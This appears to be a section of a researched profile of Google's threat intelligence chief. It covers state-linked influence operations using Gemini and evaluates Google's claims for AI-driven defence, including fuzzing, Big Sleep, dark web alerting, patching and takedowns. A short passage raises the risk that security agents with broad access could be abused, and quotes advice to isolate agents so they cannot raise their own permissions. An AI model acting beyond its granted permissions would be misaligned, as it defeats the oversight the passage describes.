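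Joyce has said that this kind of deception is older than chatbots, but two second-hand summaries of her remarks from August 2026 differ on what she said. According to *Google tehdit istihbaratı başkanı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, criminals had used AI for about eight years for social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what an attacker wants, as in phishing. According to famesystems' *Google Security Chief* (2026), she instead said that her team had tracked attackers' use of AI for around eight years, and that for a long time this use was mostly social engineering.

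The second version is more plausible, because an intelligence chief knows when her analysts started looking but can hardly know when criminals started. Both versions point to about 2018, when Joyce worked at FireEye and GTIG did not yet exist, so "her team" must include its predecessors. Both summaries give fake images as the example, and the language models of 2018 were not good enough to write many convincing phishing emails, so her remark is poor evidence that criminals had been sending AI-written ones for eight years.

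### Information operations

Information operations are coordinated attempts to influence online audiences by deception, for example with fake accounts that pose as independent people or with organised floods of comments. Unlike a phisher, the operator needs to influence many people slightly and cannot easily tell whether it has worked.

Iran-linked groups were the heaviest users here too. In the January 2025 data, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted eight of them, and they accounted for three quarters of prompts from information operations. They usually mixed their own articles with borrowed ones. They asked Gemini to make text sound as if a native English speaker had written it, and to rewrite passages on immigration and crime in a particular style. They also requested video titles and hashtags that created a sense of urgency, headlines that would rank well in search results, and a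 report critical of Bahrain. Some asked how to get more engagement on social media.

The three-quarters figure is a share of Gemini prompts, not of propaganda. A campaign that uses Gemini to polish every sentence can easily generate more prompts than one that uses another company's model to write for a far larger audience.

Chinese and Russian operators asked Gemini for less help. GTIG identified three China-linked groups. DRAGONBRIDGE, the most prolific information operation that GTIG tracks, accounted for about three quarters of their activity. It mostly used Gemini to research the features of social media platforms and politics in the United States and Taiwan, and had it write articles in only a handful of cases. Russian operators used Gemini to rewrite headlines and plan social media campaigns. They also asked about tools for building chatbots and analysing text, which suggests that some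 wanted to develop their own AI systems.

DRAGONBRIDGE had been using other AI tools for longer. As early as 2022 it used a commercial service to create news presenters for its YouTube videos, and it kept publishing AI-generated video through 2024. GTIG reported that neither the videos nor the group's AI-generated images had brought significantly higher engagement from real viewers.

Google is unusually well placed to judge this because it owns YouTube and can try to separate real viewers from fake accounts. But GTIG published no viewing figures and did not say what it compared the videos with. Google also removed the channels as soon as it discovered them, so some may not have had time to attract an audience. Engagement is also only a rough guide to influence, since a person can absorb a claim without liking or sharing the video. The finding does show that a synthetic presenter was not enough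 to attract an audience to content that few people wanted to watch, but it is weaker evidence of what a more skilful operator could achieve with the same technology.

GTIG's assessment changed little over the following year. In February 2026 GTIG wrote that operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. They had asked Gemini to help with articles, images and code. GTIG saw no successful automation and nothing it considered a breakthrough. It also had not found the material made with Gemini's help in circulation, but this is weak evidence that the material was never used, because edited text carries no visible mark of the model that edited it and a printed poster may never appear online.

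In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that operators seemed to be getting better at building tools for their own work, and that more of them were using AI-generated narration in material on contentious political topics. Its main example was Operation Overload, a pro-Russia campaign that had long made fake videos carrying the branding of well-known media organisations. Its new videos joined part of a genuine news report to a montage with a false message. The voice over the montage matched the journalist's so closely that the same person seemed to be speaking throughout, which led GTIG to suspect voice cloning.

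In the summary of that report, GTIG went further, writing that AI tools facilitate "the fabrication of digital consensus" by generating synthetic media and deepfakes at scale, and named Operation Overload as the example. Fabricating a consensus would mean making it look as though many people independently held the same opinion. The videos instead borrow the credibility of one journalist. GTIG described only "identified instances" of them, without a number, and repeated in the body of the report that AI had given information operations no breakthrough capabilities. The body is more reliable than the summary because its claims match the evidence it presents.

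GTIG did not report how many people watched the Operation Overload videos, or whether viewers believed the cloned voice was the journalist's. The only audience result in these GTIG findings is that DRAGONBRIDGE's presenters were unpopular, and that result dates from before voice cloning became a regular part of such campaigns.

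## What does she want defenders to do?

Joyce wants organisations to fix software flaws much faster and hand more defensive work to AI. She also wants technology companies to take down the infrastructure that attackers rely on instead of waiting for the next break-in. Google sells products built on these recommendations. The advice to patch quickly holds up well, but several of the figures she has given for AI's value to defenders measure something narrower than they appear to.

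Attackers have long had the advantage of choosing where to strike, while defenders have had a great deal to protect. Joyce (2025), in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news*, argued that AI now favours defenders because they own their systems and can use AI to repair them. This describes Google well, but a hospital that buys its software has to wait for the maker to fix it and then find time to install the update.

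By August 2026 Joyce was convinced that AI did more good than harm in cybersecurity, according to famesystems. Two months earlier she had told Congress that attackers might have the initiative in the short term. The two statements are compatible if most of the good comes later, but she gave no measure of either.

### Summaries, fuzzing and Big Sleep

In *Data-driven insights into AI and cybersecurity*, the written version of her April keynote, Joyce (2025) reported that Gemini helped Google write incident summaries 51% faster. Google (2024) had measured this on 300 summaries, which staff write to tell executives and other teams what happened. It estimated that a thorough summary could take nearly an hour, so the tool might save half an hour on each one. The figure doesn't measure whether Google detected or stopped any attack sooner.

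In a blind comparison, Google's security staff rated 50 summaries by the model 10% higher than 50 by people. But *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), a later Google study, found that analysts preferred human summaries of real incidents to AI ones 61% of the time. The AI summaries left out important details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. When analysts edited the AI's draft, however, reviewers preferred the result to the original human summary in 77% of comparisons. Joyce said Gemini "helps us write" summaries, which describes analysts editing AI drafts, so her claim holds as long as a person checks each draft. The time saved may be small, though, because analysts in the study typically took about three minutes to read a closed case and produce a summary, with or without an AI draft.

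Her largest number is an increase of up to 7,000% in test coverage, the amount of code that runs during tests, across 272 projects. The increase came from fuzzing, in which a tool sends a program masses of unusual input and checks for crashes, which often point to security flaws. A fuzzer can only test code that the input reaches, so somebody has to write small programs, called harnesses, that pass the input to particular functions. Google had a language model write more harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, its testing service for open-source software.

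The 7,000% came from a single project, where coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434, according to Google (2024). Almost any working harness would have produced a very large percentage from such a low starting point. The 272 projects together gained more than 370,000 lines, an average of roughly 1,400 each. Joyce's "up to" makes her sentence accurate, but a listener could easily take 7,000% for a typical result.

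More coverage doesn't guarantee safer code. In one project, Google found a new flaw in a function that a human-written harness already tested. The 26 new vulnerabilities found by the AI-written harnesses are better evidence than coverage that these harnesses help, because Google had already fuzzed those projects for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on, and had probably been there for two decades.

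Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. By November 2024 it had found its first real-world flaw, which Joyce could point to in her keynote. Her example from July 2025 is her best, because it concerns an attack rather than working hours. GTIG had intelligence that attackers were about to use an unpublished flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and Big Sleep helped identify the flaw in time for a fix. Google's *A summer of security* lists it as CVE-2025-6965. Joyce believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw. But GTIG's intelligence guided the agent's search, and Joyce doesn't explain in her column what that intelligence was or who the attackers were.

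Joyce described two tools that GTIG uses internally, but gave no error rates for either. One condenses thousands of event logs in minutes, a job that used to take hours. The other collects posts from the main channel of a hacktivist group (hackers with a political cause) and drafts a report on its methods, targets and claimed attacks. An analyst checks the report, which is wise because a group can claim attacks it never carried out. Joyce also wrote that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but Google can count only the bad messages it eventually recognises.

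### Dark web alerts

In April 2026 Joyce described a tool that uses Gemini to search the dark web, hidden parts of the internet where criminals trade stolen data and access to networks. Older tools searched for matching words, which works badly when criminals use slang. "We're looking now at a 98% accuracy rate versus a 90% false positive rate," she told Mitchell.

The two figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all posts that a tool sorts correctly, including the harmless ones it ignores. The 90% appears to be the share of a tool's alerts that turn out to be false. (Statisticians use "false positive rate" for something else again, the share of harmless posts that trigger an alert.)

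The figures also have different origins. The tool's launch announcement, *Bringing dark web intelligence into the AI era* (Wood and Alldridge, 2026), attributes the 98% to Google's internal tests. For the 90%, it quotes a user's recollection of other dark web tools from previous jobs. A fair comparison would run both kinds of tool on the same posts.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts matter to a company, and that a tool classifies 98% of each kind correctly. It catches 98 of the posts that matter, but it also flags 2% of the other 9,900, which makes 198 false alerts. About two thirds of its alerts are therefore false, even though the tool is 98% accurate.

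An older tool that caught the same 98 posts, but with 90% of its alerts false, would raise 882 false alerts and still be about 91% accurate. A tool that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate. Analysts would notice the difference between 198 false alerts and 882, but the improvement is smaller than Joyce's pairing of numbers suggests.

Google is also adding agents that investigate alerts inside a customer's systems. Security Boulevard's *Google Unleashes Gemini AI to Scour Dark Web for Corporate Threats* (2026) reports that experts warn agents with this much access could give attackers a new way in. Joyce addressed the same risk in her testimony to Congress, where she called for AI agents to run in separate parts of a network, with no authority to raise their own permissions or contact untrusted networks.

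### Faster patching

Joyce told Mitchell that there was "a very big sense of urgency to patch very quickly", and that organisations with poor patch management would have "a real problem" as attackers' scanning tools improved. Delay is riskier now that systems such as exploit_agent can turn a published fix into an attack.

Joyce gave Congress fuller advice in June. She acknowledged that a security team with an unsorted list of thousands of flaws faces immediate "patch fatigue", so she proposed a continuous loop of four steps. First, AI agents imitate an attacker to find which weaknesses an outsider could reach. Second, software ranks the flaws using those findings and intelligence about real attackers. Third, an agent such as Google's CodeMender writes, tests and applies repairs. Fourth, other agents watch for intrusions and respond to them.

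Google sells this loop as a product called AI Threat Defense. It follows a four-step framework and combines Gemini, CodeMender, Mandiant's intelligence and Wiz, a cloud security company Google owns. Joyce's testimony cites the product's launch announcement in a footnote. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the product alongside the group's November 2026 findings when they were released.

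An organisation can patch faster without buying anything from Google, so Google's commercial interest doesn't undermine that advice. But it is a reason to want independent evidence for automatic repair, which Joyce said "effectively eliminates the human bottleneck". The people whom automation would remove from the process often check whether an update will break something. Updates can also be malicious. Joyce's testimony describes a criminal group that claimed to have compromised popular GitHub repositories, and an organisation that installs every new version immediately would be among the first to receive malicious code from such an attack.

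### The September 2026 study

Google Threat Intelligence Group's own data mostly support the emphasis on speed. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on September 30, 2026, covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures of new flaws more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. This supports Joyce's advice to rank flaws before fixing them.

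| Exploited flaws | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Monthly average | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days, monthly average | 8 | 11 |
| Total that GTIG rated high risk | 28 | 75 |

GTIG thought that most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that already have a published fix, and that attackers might be using AI to turn fixes into attacks. The averages fit the first claim, since they imply that n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7, while zero-days rose by 3. Fast patching works best against n-days, but defenders may have only days to do it. In February, for example, one group exploited a flaw in software from the remote access company BeyondTrust within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week. An AI research agent had found the flaw to help defenders, but attackers also learned where to look from the disclosure.

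However, zero-days still made up about 60% of the flaws exploited in 2026, and customers couldn't patch them because no fix existed yet. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that GTIG counted 22 in August alone. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, Mandiant put the first attack at an average of seven days before the fix, though a few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could greatly lengthen that average. Even so, patching may come too late. In September, Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, told customers of Citrix NetScaler, a networking product under attack, to look for intruders before installing the fix, because patching alone might not remove them.

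The study also helps to test Joyce's August claim that "more zero-days are being found than ever before". According to Sabah's summary of her remarks, reports were also flooding bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and many companies were struggling to patch. If she meant previously unknown flaws, as famesystems understood her, the doubling of disclosures supports her claim. GTIG's yearly counts cover only zero-days that attackers exploited. It tracked 90 in 2025, fewer than the record of 100 in 2023. At the average rate so far, 2026 would break that record by December, but about a quarter of the year's cases so far came in August, the month she spoke.

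AI's role in this is harder to establish. Half of the flaws that GTIG considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG thought this was largely because researchers point their AI agents at important software. The data also undercount AI discoveries, because public records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws without publishing them. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that they were still only 3% of the total and that GTIG attributed the rise to the number of vendors affected and the timing of their announcements. GTIG called the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

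VulnCheck, an outside company that tracks vulnerabilities, reached a conclusion close to Joyce's. It found that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity thought that, for now, advanced AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. VulnCheck also identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, over three times GTIG's total for eight months, so the totals depend heavily on the source and its counting method.

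Joyce's advice to the public is calmer than her advice to companies. In the August interview, she said that people who don't work in security and aren't specific targets of a serious attacker have no reason to panic. That is sensible, since one person can do little about a flaw in a company's server. But it isn't a reason to put off updates, because attackers also exploit flaws in bulk without choosing each victim.

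### The disruption unit

Joyce announced in August 2025 that Google was setting up a unit to interrupt attackers' operations. She was looking for "legal and ethical disruption", according to CyberScoop's *Google previews cyber ‘disruption unit’*, and said defenders had to stop merely reacting. She launched the unit in her RSA Conference keynote in March 2026. It obtains court orders to take down web infrastructure, publicly exposes hacking groups and uses what it learns to improve Google's products.

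Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* explains that Google considers the unit's work defensive because it cuts off attackers' routes without hacking into their networks. Joyce argued that private companies have technical capabilities that government agencies sometimes lack, because the companies run the infrastructure that attackers abuse.

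Her main example was IPIDEA, a residential proxy network that made its customers' traffic appear to come from household devices. More than 500 threat actors used it, including criminals and groups linked to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Google took legal action against companies selling the service, seized infrastructure and redirected some of the network's traffic to stop it reaching the operators. Joyce said that Okta, which manages logins, then saw a 90% fall in IPIDEA's exit nodes, the devices that relayed the disguised traffic.

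That is a large effect on the network, but it doesn't show how many attacks stopped. The 500 threat actors could have moved to another proxy service, and Joyce gave no figure for how long the fall lasted. At the August 2025 event, Megan Stifel of the Institute for Security and Technology had raised this problem about tougher action against hackers in general, asking, "Is this working? How do we know?"

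Uren (2025), in *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife*, pointed out that takedowns were not new, since Microsoft had pioneered court-ordered ones in 2010. He could name only two that involved Google. He suspected that Google wanted to go further, as the security company Sophos had when it secretly installed monitoring software on devices that hackers were using to study its firewalls. Uren approved of this, because a company protecting its own products has a much narrower licence than one hunting criminals in general. Brandon Wales, a former senior US cybersecurity official, said that if companies were to go on the offensive, Congress would have to clarify what they could legally do.

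At the launch, Joyce replied that the unit was not a "hacking back" initiative and made "legal and ethical use of intelligence to protect our own platforms". Her reply rules out the Sophos approach, at least as stated policy, but doesn't answer Stifel's question. It also describes the unit's work too narrowly, since IPIDEA was not a Google service and Carmakal told reporters that the effort went beyond "disabling things within the Google ecosystem". Her description better fits another operation, against a China-based espionage group that was targeting telecommunications companies and governments in 42 countries and controlled its malware through Google Sheets.
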